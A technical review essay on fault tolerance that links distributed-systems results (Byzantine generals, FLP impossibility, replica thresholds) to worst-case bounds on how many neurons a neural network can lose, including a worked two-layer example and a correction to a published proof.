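# Fault Tolerance and Graceful Degradation: From Distributed Systems to Neural Networks

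## Background: faults, thresholds and neural networks

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering correct service while some of its parts are defective. Graceful degradation is a weaker property, in which service worsens roughly in proportion to the damage instead of collapsing all at once. Engineers have wanted both for about as long as they have built computers, and John von Neumann was working on reliable machines made of unreliable components in the 1950s. From about 1980, researchers in distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages, developed an exact theory of how many computers can fail, for a given task and kind of failure, before no method can guarantee a correct result.

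An artificial neural network also consists of many simple parts that pass values to one another, and it often keeps working after losing some of them. Since the 2010s, researchers have therefore tried applying the theory of distributed systems to neural networks. The part that fails may be a single neuron, an arithmetic unit on a chip, one of the many machines that train a large model, or a whole model among several. Some of the theory's results apply almost unchanged, but others rest on assumptions that neural networks violate, so it helps to understand the original assumptions first.

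### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though people use the words more or less interchangeably in everyday English. Most of these engineers follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

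A memory cell that is stuck at 1 is a fault, which lies dormant as long as the program stores a 1 there. Once the program stores a 0, the cell still holds a 1, and the machine's state contains an error. If a wrong bank balance then appears on the screen, the system has failed. But if the program overwrites the bad bit before reading it, or never needs it for the answer, the error doesn't cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that this is true of many errors. One reason is redundancy, which means anything in a system beyond the minimum that its job requires. Designers add some redundancy on purpose and some by accident, and Avižienis and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a system without any redundancy.

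How the three words apply also depends on the level of description. When a component fails, its failure is a fault in the larger system. For example, a chip that multiplies two numbers incorrectly has failed, but the computer that contains it has so far only acquired a fault. Failures can be traced down to smaller and smaller parts until the analyst chooses to ignore what is inside them, and those parts are the units of failure. An analysis that takes the machine as its unit can reach quite different conclusions from one that takes the neuron.

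### The ladder of failure models

A failure model is an assumption about what a broken part may do. The usual models form a ladder from mild to severe.

The least severe type is the crash failure, in which a part works correctly until it stops and sends nothing more. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996), a crashed process (a running program that takes part in the computation) never recovers. In an omission failure, a part skips some of its messages but is otherwise correct. In a timing failure, a part sends the right value too early or too late. The most severe type is the Byzantine failure, in which a part may send any value, including different values to different recipients, and may coordinate with other broken parts.

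Each type of failure includes the less severe types. A crash amounts to omitting every message after a certain moment, and an omitted message is one that arrives infinitely late. A Byzantine part may do any of this, or may behave correctly for a long time before it fails. A method that tolerates Byzantine failures therefore tolerates all the others, but it usually needs more resources.

Byzantine faults can occur in ordinary hardware without any malice. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the example of an input device that puts a marginal voltage on a shared wire, so that some processors read the signal as 0 and others as 1.

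Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, defines a fail-stop component as one that, when it fails, first enters a state that other components can detect and then halts. In a plain crash, the component halts without first entering such a state, though some authors use "fail-stop" for any crash. Schneider thinks it prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine failures and finds the fail-stop assumption good enough for most others. If a component fails in a worse way than the design assumed, the system's fault-tolerance guarantee no longer holds.

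### Synchronous and asynchronous systems

When a computer does not answer, it may have crashed or it may be slow, and whether anyone can tell the difference depends on timing. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) call a system synchronous if it has known, fixed upper limits on the time a message takes to arrive and on the factor by which one processor can run faster than another. An asynchronous system has no such limits.

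If message delays and clock differences have known limits, a receiver can detect that a message was not sent. Suppose a message takes at most μ to produce and deliver, and any two working clocks differ by at most τ. A message due to start at time T must then arrive by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. With μ at 50 milliseconds and τ at 5, a receiver that has heard nothing by 55 milliseconds after T on its own clock can conclude that the sender sent nothing. Without such limits, the message could still be on its way, however long the receiver waits.

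In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) studied consensus, in which all working processes must settle on one common value, 0 or 1. They proved that in a fully asynchronous system no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may crash unannounced. This holds even though the network in their model is perfectly reliable. Their proof first finds a starting position from which both outcomes are still possible. It then shows that from any such undecided position, messages can be delivered in an order that includes the oldest waiting message and leaves the system still undecided. Repeating this step gives an endless run in which every message arrives but the processes never reach a decision. No process crashes in that run, but because one could, the protocol cannot rely on waiting for any particular process.

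Fischer and colleagues concluded only that agreement needs some further assumption, not that it is hopeless in practice. Dwork and colleagues supplied one called partial synchrony, in which the limit on message delivery time is either unknown, or known but holds only from some unknown moment onward.

### State machine replication

The standard defence against a failing machine is to run the same program on several. Schneider's tutorial describes the general method, state machine replication. Here, a state machine is a program whose outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it has processed, not on the clock or how fast it runs. If several copies, or replicas, start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, every working replica produces the same outputs. The order matters, since an account that holds 100 ends at 300 if the requests are "add 50" and then "double",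 but at 250 in the reverse order.

Schneider calls a system *t* fault tolerant if it meets its specification as long as no more than *t* components become faulty during the period of interest. This report uses *f* instead of *t*. Engineers had more often used statistics such as the mean time between failures. Schneider prefers the count because it makes explicit the assumption the system depends on, and because it measures the architecture rather than the quality of the parts.

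Tolerating f failures takes f + 1 fail-stop replicas, because any output they produce is correct and one replica is still running after f failures. Byzantine replicas can produce wrong outputs, so 2f + 1 are needed for the correct outputs to outnumber the wrong ones. If one of three replicas is faulty and they return 7, 7 and 9, the majority value of 7 is correct whichever replica is faulty. With only two replicas returning 7 and 9, there is no way to tell which value is correct. These counts are sufficient only if each failure affects a single replica, which is why designers put the replicas on physically and electrically separate machines.

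### One traitor among three generals, then among four

Voting on outputs assumes that all the replicas received the same input. Lamport and colleagues saw that this assumption can fail, because each input comes from a single device, and a faulty device can send different values to different replicas. The replicas will then compute different answers even if they are all working correctly. To prevent this, they have to agree on what the device sent, which is harder than voting on the outputs.

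They put it as a story. A commanding general must send an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants by messenger. Any of the generals, the commander included, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent. Messages arrive intact, the receiver knows who sent them, and everyone notices a missing one. (The generals were Albanian at first. Lamport recalls in a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that Jack Goldberg, mindful of Albanians living outside Albania, advised finding a different name, and that "Byzantine" then occurred to Lamport.)

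With three generals, no method works if one is a traitor. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received "attack" from the commander and a report of "retreat" from Lieutenant 2, and the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and reports "retreat" to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has the same two messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning with the orders exchanged, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's "retreat". The two loyal lieutenants then act differently, which the first condition forbids. More messages would not help, because a traitor who lies consistently can keep the two situations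 looking identical. Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally convincing "proofs" of false results, and refer to their earlier paper for the rigorous version.

With a fourth general, the loyal generals can agree despite one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays it to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values received, or "retreat" if there is no majority. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the loyal commander's order is *v*, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each receive *v* twice and an arbitrary value from Lieutenant 3, so both choose *v*. If the commander is the traitor and sends three arbitrary values *x*, *y* and *z*, the lieutenants are all loyal and relay what they received, so they all have the same three values, apply the same rule and reach the same decision.

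In general, agreement without signatures requires at least 3f + 1 generals when f of them are traitors. This lower limit follows from the fact that three generals cannot reach agreement if one is a traitor. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one by each simulating two of the six, because the traitor would control only two of the simulated generals. With 3f + 1 generals, repeating the relaying step is enough to reach agreement, but the number of messages grows quickly. A single order takes nine messages with one traitor among four generals and 156 with two among seven.

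Requiring only approximate agreement does not lower the threshold. Lamport and colleagues showed that any method that gets three generals to attack within ten minutes of one another would also solve the exact problem. The commander could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who arrives at a time close to either value acts on it. One who arrives at a time in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided.

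Signatures reduce the number of generals needed. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, three generals can handle one traitor. A lieutenant can no longer falsely claim that a loyal commander ordered a retreat, and a commander who signs two different orders is exposed when the lieutenants compare them.

### Why there is no single threshold

The figures 2f + 1 and 3f + 1 both concern Byzantine failures, and they do not conflict. With 2f + 1 replicas, correct outputs outvote f wrong ones, provided that the replicas already share their inputs. Getting them to share their inputs, without signatures, takes 3f + 1 participants. Timing moves the numbers again. Dwork and colleagues brought together their own and earlier results on the smallest number of processors that can reach consensus despite f failures:

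| Type of failure | Synchronous | Partially synchronous communication | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Omission | any number | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

"Any number" means that the survivors can agree however many others have failed. The middle column is stricter because a slow processor can temporarily look like a crashed one. Suppose 2f processors must survive f crashes. Each half must be able to decide alone, in case the other half has crashed. If messages between the halves are only late, the two halves may reach different decisions. Adding one processor prevents this, because decisions can then require a majority, and any two majorities share a member. With Byzantine failures, the shared member might be faulty,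 so the two groups must share more than f processors. A group can wait for answers from only n − f of the n processors. Two such groups share at least n − 2f members, which exceeds f only when n is at least 3f + 1.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network computes a function: numbers go in, and numbers come out. Its basic part is the neuron, which takes several input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. In symbols, with inputs $y_i$, weights $w_i$, bias $b$ and activation function φ, the neuron's output is

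$$y = \varphi\Big(\sum_i w_i y_i + b\Big).$$

A classic choice for φ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A neuron with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.5 has the sum 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its output is the sigmoid of 1, about 0.731. Many newer networks use simpler functions, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

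In a feed-forward network, the kind that most of the theory deals with, neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it, and the last layer's values give the output. A single layer between input and output, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy. This result guarantees that suitable weights exist but does not show how to find them.

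Training finds the weights. The network starts with random weights and processes examples for which the right answer is known. A loss function measures how far its outputs are from those answers. Backpropagation then works backwards from the output through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples. No one assigns a function to an individual neuron, whereas the designer of a replicated service knows exactly what each replica is for.

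To follow an error through such a network one needs to know how much a function can magnify it. The Lipschitz constant K of a function is the largest possible ratio between a difference in its outputs and the difference in inputs that produced it:

$$K = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{|\varphi(x) - \varphi(y)|}{|x - y|}.$$

For the sigmoid, K is 1/4. Its slope at any point is φ(x)(1 − φ(x)), which is largest when φ(x) is 1/2, where it equals 1/4. In the example above, suppose the second input is wrongly read as 0 instead of 0.5. The sum rises from 1 to 2.5, so the output can change by at most 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375. It actually rises from 0.731 to 0.924, about half that much. A bound built on K always holds, but it can overestimate the change because K is the slope at the steepest part of the curve. Between 5 and 6, for example, the sigmoid rises by only about 0.004.

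Large language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which dates from 2017. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, often several dozen. Each block has an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which applies a small layered network of the kind just described to each token separately. A residual connection around each step adds the step's result to the vector instead of replacing the vector, so a step that output only zeros would leave the vector unchanged. After the last block, a final layer converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

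El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, brought the two subjects together by treating each neuron as a process that can fail on its own. They asked how many neurons a trained network can lose if it was not trained with failures in mind and may not be retrained afterwards. The smallest network that can do a job cannot lose any, but designers do not know how small that network is and usually build a larger one. These larger networks often survive some losses in practice. Experience is a poor basis for a guarantee, though, because ten neurons out of a thousand can fail in more than 10²³ combinations, and each would need testing on every possible input. The question is whether one can instead use the finished network's layers, its weights and the constant K to determine in advance how many neurons it can lose.

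## Treating a neuron as a process that can crash

Calculating how many neurons a network can lose requires first defining what a failed neuron does and what the neurons after it receive. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui took both definitions from distributed computing. In their model, each neuron is a process, and each synapse is a one-way message channel between two neurons. Every neuron in a layer sends its output to all the neurons in the next layer. The nodes that supply the inputs and receive the final output are clients of the network, not parts of it, so the model excludes their failures.

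A correct neuron sends the value determined by its weights and activation function. A crashed neuron sends nothing, and the neurons after it receive 0 from it. A Byzantine neuron may send any value. Synapses can fail in the same ways. A crashed synapse acts as if its weight were 0, and a Byzantine synapse delivers a wrong value. Neurons and synapses fail independently of one another.

The rule for crashes works because the synapses are synchronous channels, so a missing value cannot still be on its way. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also found a use for the rule when no neuron has crashed. If a network can tolerate losing f neurons in some layer, the next layer does not have to wait for the f slowest ones. Once the other values arrive, it can signal the slow neurons to stop computing and count their values as 0, which does no more harm than if those neurons had crashed.

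The network must approximate a target function F with an error of at most ε, where F assigns each input a number between 0 and 1. It tolerates f failures if the error stays within ε on every input, no matter which f neurons fail.

### One Byzantine neuron is enough

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's first result is negative. If a synapse can carry a value of any size, no neural network tolerates even one Byzantine neuron. To prove it, take a Byzantine neuron in the last layer, with a weight w ≠ 0 to the output, and let R be the sum of what all the other neurons contribute on some input X. If the neuron sends the value v, the output is R + wv, which misses F(X) by more than ε whenever

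$$|v| > \frac{\varepsilon + |F(X) - R|}{|w|}.$$

For example, suppose the allowed error is 0.1, the faulty neuron's weight is 0.01, and the other neurons together give exactly the right answer. The faulty neuron can still push the error past the limit by sending 11, which adds 0.11 to the output.

Adding more neurons does not help, because a neural network's output is a weighted sum, in which a message counts in proportion to its size. Adding a fourth general helped the other three because generals take a majority vote, in which an absurd message counts for no more than a sensible one. The damage is limited if the faulty neuron is in an earlier layer of a sigmoid network, where a huge value can push the next layer's neurons no further than 0 or 1. The lemma still holds, because a network that tolerates one failure has to tolerate it in every position, including the last layer.

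El Mhamdi and Guerraoui could get a positive result only by assuming what they call bounded transmission, which means that no synapse leading from a Byzantine neuron carries a value greater than some number C in absolute value. With C = 1, the faulty neuron in the example can contribute only between −0.01 and 0.01 to the output.

Their justification is that a biological synapse can transport only so much electric charge, but neither of the two papers they cite in support measures such a limit. *The Limiting Information Capacity of a Neuronal Link* (MacKay and McCulloch, 1952) calculates a theoretical maximum of between 1,000 and 3,000 bits per second for a synapse, which is a limit on information, not on the size of a signal. Two of the paper's premises are more relevant to the model. It treats a nerve impulse as simply present or absent, and it takes about 250 impulses per second as a reasonable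 upper limit for a steady response. If a neuron's output represents its firing rate, the output therefore has a maximum, and C can be set to that value.

*An evaluation of causes for unreliability of synaptic transmission* (Allen and Stevens, 1994) reported that at single synapses in the hippocampus, more than half of the arriving impulses evoke no response in the receiving cell. This is evidence that messages are lost, but it is little evidence of how large a message can be. In the hierarchy of failure models, these losses are omission failures, and they happen regularly at healthy synapses. According to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, a review of synaptic noise, the average probability that an impulse releases any neurotransmitter ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 at synapses in the central nervous system.

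The assumption is true in digital hardware but may be of little use. A standard 32-bit number can be as large as about 3 × 10³⁸, and a guarantee with that value for C is worthless unless the designer clips the signals to a much smaller range. Piuri had already objected in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (2001) that many methods for making neural networks robust assumed that errors are small, which is often wrong for digital circuits.

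### When zero means silence

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui used the sigmoid, whose output always lies strictly between 0 and 1. They note in a footnote that a correct neuron therefore never outputs 0, so a 0 can only mean a crash. This makes a crashed neuron similar to Schneider's fail-stop component, whose failure other components can detect. The receiving neurons only add up their inputs, so the network doesn't use this information, but an engineer monitoring the chip could.

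Other activation functions do not have this property. The hyperbolic tangent, which El Mhamdi and Guerraoui mention as the other popular choice, ranges from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly 0 whenever its sum is negative, which in many networks is much of the time, so a single output of 0 is not enough to tell a crashed neuron from an idle one. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) extended the model to ReLU networks and repeated the footnote, although it is false for them. The paper's bounds still hold because they depend only on how large an output a crash can remove.

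Switching from sigmoid to ReLU also changes how much harm a crash does. A sigmoid neuron's output is always positive, so a crash always removes something. A crashed ReLU neuron does no harm on inputs for which it would have output 0 anyway. Avižienis and colleagues would call the fault dormant on those inputs. On other inputs, it can do more harm than a crashed sigmoid neuron, because a ReLU's output has no maximum. The sigmoid calculation uses 1 as the largest value a crash can remove, but for ReLU, El Mhamdi and colleagues have to use a number specific to the network, which grows with the range of its inputs.

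### Neurons are not replicas

Schneider could describe a replicated service by a single number, the count of failures it survives, because its replicas are interchangeable. Neurons generally aren't interchangeable, because each computes something different and the next layer gives each a different weight.

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes two toy networks that are extreme cases. One outputs the average of n values, and the other outputs the first value and ignores the rest. If n is 100 and every value is 1, both networks output 1. Losing any one neuron lowers the averaging network's output to 0.99. The copying network could lose 99 of its neurons with no effect, but losing the first one lowers its output to 0. If the allowed error is 0.05, the averaging network tolerates five crashes and the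 copying network tolerates none. Both have the same number of neurons, so a usable guarantee has to account for the weights and, in deeper networks, the layer in which each failure occurs.

Large language models seem to partly resemble the copying network. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) cites earlier findings that conventionally trained models depend on a few unusually large "super weights", and that the number of such features grows the longer a model trains. The paper describes each as a single point of failure.

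Neurons can be made interchangeable, at least within small groups. *Multi-Neuron Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Spiking Neural Networks* (Lynch, 2024) does this in networks that recognise concepts made up of simpler concepts, assigning the same number m of neurons to every concept. Each neuron has a small, independent probability of failing at the start, and a failed neuron never fires. The network recognises a concept if, with high probability, all but a small fraction of the concept's m neurons fire. The weights in these networks lie between 0 and 1, so a silent neuron can only lower the sums in later layers. A crash may therefore cause the network to miss a concept, but never to recognise one that is absent. Ordinary networks also have negative weights, so a crash can raise or lower the output.

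*Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations* (Lynch, 2024) treats a network with many unreliable neurons per concept as an implementation of a simpler, abstract network with one reliable neuron per concept. In the same way, replicated machines implement the single reliable machine that their users believe they are using.

Neurons also differ from replicas in that they don't have to agree, which helps the network. Loyal generals need a common plan because each of them acts on it separately. Neurons in the same layer are supposed to produce different values, and only the final output has to stay within ε of the target. A Byzantine neuron can send different values to different neurons, as a traitor can to other generals, but this does little extra damage because the receivers don't have to agree on what it sent and C limits each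 message separately.

This is also why the 3f + 1 threshold does not apply here, even though Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement is as hard as exact agreement. Their result concerns several generals who must each decide, any of whom may be a traitor. A neural network delivers its output to one client, which is assumed to work.

A neural network cannot discard a wrong value by majority vote, as a replicated system can when most of its replicas are correct. A weighted sum can only dilute a wrong term among the correct ones. Each failure may therefore reduce the network's accuracy, and the network tolerates failures only while its accuracy stays above the required level.

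### Stuck-at faults before 2017

The ideas of a silent neuron and a malicious one both predate 2017. Engineers who test digital circuits have long worked with stuck-at faults, in which a signal stays at one value whatever the rest of the circuit does, as a crashed neuron's output stays at 0.

The early theory mostly dealt with one fault at a time. In *Maximally fault tolerant neural networks* (1992), Neti, Schneider and Young used neural networks to study how the auditory system locates sounds. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui called this paper the only theoretical attempt they knew of to make fault tolerance a goal of training, and noted that it covers the crash of only a single neuron. In 1995, Phatak and Koren represented many kinds of permanent damage as stuck-at faults and studied how much redundancy a network needs to survive any one of them.

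Piuri's analysis, the most detailed on the hardware side, separated four places where an error can arise inside a neuron: an incoming signal, a weight or its multiplication, the sum, and the activation function. Piuri simulated networks of three and five layers that sorted inputs into six classes, some of them with about twice as many neurons as they needed. A wrong value at one synapse made little difference, but a wrong output from one neuron often caused substantial misclassification, even in the larger networks. Retraining the damaged network almost eliminated the effect of the synapse errors but left some of the effect of the neuron errors, especially when the faulty neuron was in the output layer. Piuri concluded, contrary to the common view at the time, that neural networks are not inherently fault tolerant.

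An earlier paper, *A Note on the Complexity of Reliability in Neural Networks* (Berman, Parberry and Schnitger, 1992), proved that a network can tolerate random malicious faults if the number of neurons grows log-linearly and each neuron may take as many inputs as necessary. This doesn't contradict the lemma about a single Byzantine neuron, because the paper's networks are discrete. Each neuron can send only values from a fixed set, so its transmission is already bounded.

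### Choosing what fails as a unit

The assumption that neurons fail independently suits hardware in which every neuron is a separate physical object. In neuromorphic chips, circuits act as the neurons, whereas an ordinary processor simulates them in software. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had such chips in mind, and cited an IBM design that ran image-processing networks on 25 to 275 milliwatts. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a 150-neuron chip on a satellite that might lose up to 50 neurons to solar radiation in ten years. The assumption is reasonable for such scattered damage and for the gradual loss of single cells in a brain, but not for a stroke, which kills neighbouring cells together.

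Most neural networks, however, run as programs on shared hardware. Piuri compared how faults affect several chip designs. In analog chips with a separate component for every neuron and synapse, each physical fault corresponds to one error in the abstract network, and it is safe to assume that errors are independent, apart from those caused by faults in common equipment such as the power supply. Many digital chips save space by having one component do the work of several neurons in turn, so one physical fault can cause many errors. In one design, a layer's outputs travel along a chain of nodes that represent the next layer's neurons, and a fault in the link that feeds the chain gives every neuron in the next layer wrong inputs.

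Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, share their components even more heavily. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each. It needs a million multiplications, so on a processor with 1,000 multipliers, each multiplier would do 1,000 of them. If one multiplier is broken and all its products belong to the same neuron, that neuron becomes Byzantine. If the program divides the work differently, the broken multiplier can corrupt one product in each of the 1,000 neurons. The processor then uses the same multiplier for the next layer.

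This doesn't invalidate a worst-case guarantee. A network that tolerates any f failed neurons tolerates them whether they failed separately or for one shared reason. But on shared hardware a single defect may already exceed f, and any calculation that multiplies the failure probabilities of individual neurons gives the wrong answer. A better remedy is often to choose a different unit of failure, one that matches how the hardware breaks:

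| Unit of failure | What a crash removes | Where the unit fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | One connection | Damaged memory cells, failed synapses |
| Neuron | One output and every connection that carries it onward | Neuromorphic and analog chips |
| Layer | All the outputs of one layer | Designs in which one link feeds a whole layer |
| Chip | Everything that the chip was computing | Large models spread over many processors |
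| Machine | The whole network, or the part that the machine hosts | Replicated services, distributed training |
| Model | One complete answer | Several models that answer the same question |

If the unit that fails is the machine, state machine replication applies directly. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui do not pursue this option because a network that must fit on one machine cannot grow very large. Splitting the network among machines and replicating each part avoids that limit, but it brings back the problem of synchronizing messages between the parts.

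For the smallest units in the table, the choice of unit matters less because results for one often convert into results for another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat a neuron failure as a special case of weight failure, since a crashed neuron is equivalent to one whose outgoing weights are all 0. An error of size λ on a synapse changes the receiving neuron's output by at most Kλ, or λ/4 for a sigmoid. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui use this bound to derive their limits for synapses from those for neurons.

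McCourt and colleagues chose a unit of failure smaller than a neuron, a block of four of the many products that make up its weighted sum. The chip they have in mind checks the running total after each block and discards the block if the check fails, so a fault removes a small part of one neuron's input. In their simulations, each block fails independently with the same probability, and the faults change every time the model runs, whereas a neuron that fails at the start in Lynch's model never recovers. The faults affect only the large matrix products in the attention and feed-forward steps, which make up more than 99% of the arithmetic in large models. McCourt and colleagues assume that everything else, including the activation functions, runs on hardware that never fails.

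## The tolerance budget: how many neurons can fail in the worst case

How many neurons a finished network can lose depends first on how much accuracy it has to spare. Suppose a task allows an error of up to ε, and the intact network's error never exceeds a smaller number ε′. Failures can then change the output by up to ε − ε′ without violating the specification. This difference is the tolerance budget. A network that only just meets its specification has a budget of 0 and cannot safely lose any neurons. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call a network over-provisioned if ε′ is smaller than ε.

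### A network with one layer

Take a network with a single layer of neurons, whose output is the weighted sum of the neurons' values $y_i$. If a set $I$ of f neurons crashes, their terms disappear from the sum, and the output changes by

$$\Big|\sum_{i \in I} w_i y_i\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} |w_i|\, y_i \;\le\; f\, w_m .$$

The last step uses two facts. A sigmoid neuron's value is always below 1, and no output weight is larger in absolute value than the largest one, $w_m$. The intact network may already have been wrong by ε′, and in the worst case the two errors point in the same direction and add up. The total error is then at most ε′ + f·$w_m$, which stays within ε as long as

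$$f \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_m}.$$

The formula correctly gives 0.05/0.01 = 5 crashes for the averaging network from the previous section and 0.05/1 = 0.05, which means none, for the copying network.

The number of neurons does not appear in the formula, so adding neurons helps only if the larger network is more accurate or has smaller weights. The formula is also needlessly strict when one weight is much larger than the others, because it counts every crashed neuron as if it had the largest weight. Suppose the budget is 0.15 and the output weights are 0.1 for one neuron and 0.01 for all the rest. The formula guarantees only that the network can survive one crash. But the six largest weights add up to 0.1 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15, so the network can lose any six neurons.

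### Following one error forward

In a deeper network, a failed neuron also causes healthy neurons in later layers to send wrong values. If the output of a neuron in layer *l* is wrong by at most C, we can find the worst-case damage by following that error through the later layers to the network's output.

Every neuron in the next layer multiplies the wrong value by a weight. If $w_m^{(l+1)}$ is the largest weight leading into that layer, each neuron's sum is wrong by at most $w_m^{(l+1)} C$. The activation function can magnify a difference by at most its Lipschitz constant K, so each neuron's output is wrong by at most $K w_m^{(l+1)} C$. In the worst case, all $N_{l+1}$ neurons in the layer make this error in the same direction, and the sum in a neuron one layer further on is wrong by up to $N_{l+1} w_m^{(l+2)}$ times that error. Each additional layer therefore multiplies the error by K,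 by the number of neurons in the layer and by the largest weight leading into it. The final output is a weighted sum with no activation function, so the last step multiplies by a weight but not by K.

If some neurons in a later layer have failed too, they do not pass the error on, because what they send no longer depends on what they receive. Their own errors enter the total separately. If $f_j$ of the neurons in layer *j* have failed, that layer can multiply the total error passing through it by at most $a_j = K\,(N_j - f_j)\,w_m^{(j)}$. In a network with L layers, the sum of all the contributions is what El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the forward error propagation, or Fep:

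$$\mathrm{Fep} = C\, w_m^{(L+1)} \big( f_L + f_{L-1}\, a_L + f_{L-2}\, a_{L-1} a_L + \dots + f_1\, a_2 a_3 \cdots a_L \big) .$$

The network tolerates the failures if Fep is at most ε − ε′. For crashes in a sigmoid network, C is 1 because a crash removes at most 1 from a neuron's output. An engineer can calculate Fep without running the network, using only the layer sizes, the largest weight in each layer and K.

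### An example with two layers

Suppose a sigmoid network has two layers, with 20 neurons in the second. The largest weight into the second layer is 0.5, and the largest weight into the output is 0.05. The task allows an error of 0.20 and the intact network's error is at most 0.04, which leaves a budget of 0.16. With K = 0.25, the formula for crashes becomes

$$\mathrm{Fep} = 0.05\, f_2 + 0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \times (20 - f_2)\, f_1 .$$

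| Crashes in layer 1 | Crashes in layer 2 | Fep | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | Yes |
| 0 | 3 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.169 | No |
| 0 | 4 | 0.20 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | No |

Three crashes are safe if they all happen in the second layer, but two may be too many if one of them is in the first. The limit on failures is therefore a list of numbers, one for each layer. A single threshold in Schneider's style must hold for the worst placement, so for this network it is one.

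A crash in the first layer adds 2.5 times as much to the worst-case output error as one in the second, because K × N₂ × $w_m^{(2)}$ = 0.25 × 20 × 0.5 = 2.5. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui write that the effect of a failure grows exponentially with the depth of its layer, and they point to the repeated multiplication by K. For a standard sigmoid, though, K is 1/4, so this multiplication makes early failures less harmful. A first-layer crash does more harm than a second-layer one only if the number of neurons and the size of the weights are large enough to bring the whole product above 1.

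### What the proof establishes

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe their bounds as tight. To show this in the single-layer case, they have an adversary crash the neurons with the largest weights, on an input for which all of those neurons send nearly 1 and the intact network is already wrong by ε′ in the same direction as the error from the crashes. On such an input, one more crash than the formula allows breaks the specification. They assume that such an input exists, but in many networks it does not. Suppose two neurons have the same output weight $w_m$, and one computes the sigmoid of x while the other computes the sigmoid of −x. Their values always add up to 1, so crashing both changes the output by exactly $w_m$ on every input, half the change that the formula counts.

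So "tight" means that nobody can improve the formula without using more information about the network. Some networks never reach the bound, so a network whose Fep exceeds its budget may still be safe. A sigmoid network with several layers cannot quite reach the bound, because the sigmoid has its maximum slope at only one point. In the example, a single first-layer crash can change the output by at most about 0.1244, slightly less than the bound of 0.125.

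The proof for Byzantine neurons contains a mistake. If a neuron should send y but sends y + λ, the output changes by the weight times the deviation λ. The proof instead multiplies the weight by the whole value y + λ, then applies the assumption that no faulty neuron can send more than C in absolute value. But the deviation can exceed C, since a neuron that should send almost 1 and sends −C is wrong by almost C + 1.

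This is enough to break the guarantee. With C = 1, the printed formula gives 0.15 for three Byzantine neurons in the example's second layer, which is within the budget. But if all three have the maximum weight and send −1 when they should send nearly 1, the output moves by nearly 0.30. The formula does even worse when C is close to 0, where it gives almost no damage. A neuron that can send almost nothing has in effect crashed, and can add up to $w_m$ to the output error.

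Replacing C with C + 1 corrects the theorem for sigmoid networks. With C = 1, each Byzantine failure then adds twice as much to the error bound as a crash, and the example network can tolerate only one Byzantine failure, which must be in its second layer. The printed formula is correct if C is at least 1 and faulty neurons cannot send negative values, which is a reasonable assumption if a neuron's output represents a firing rate. The correction does not affect crashes, because a crashed neuron's error equals the value it should have sent, which is below 1.

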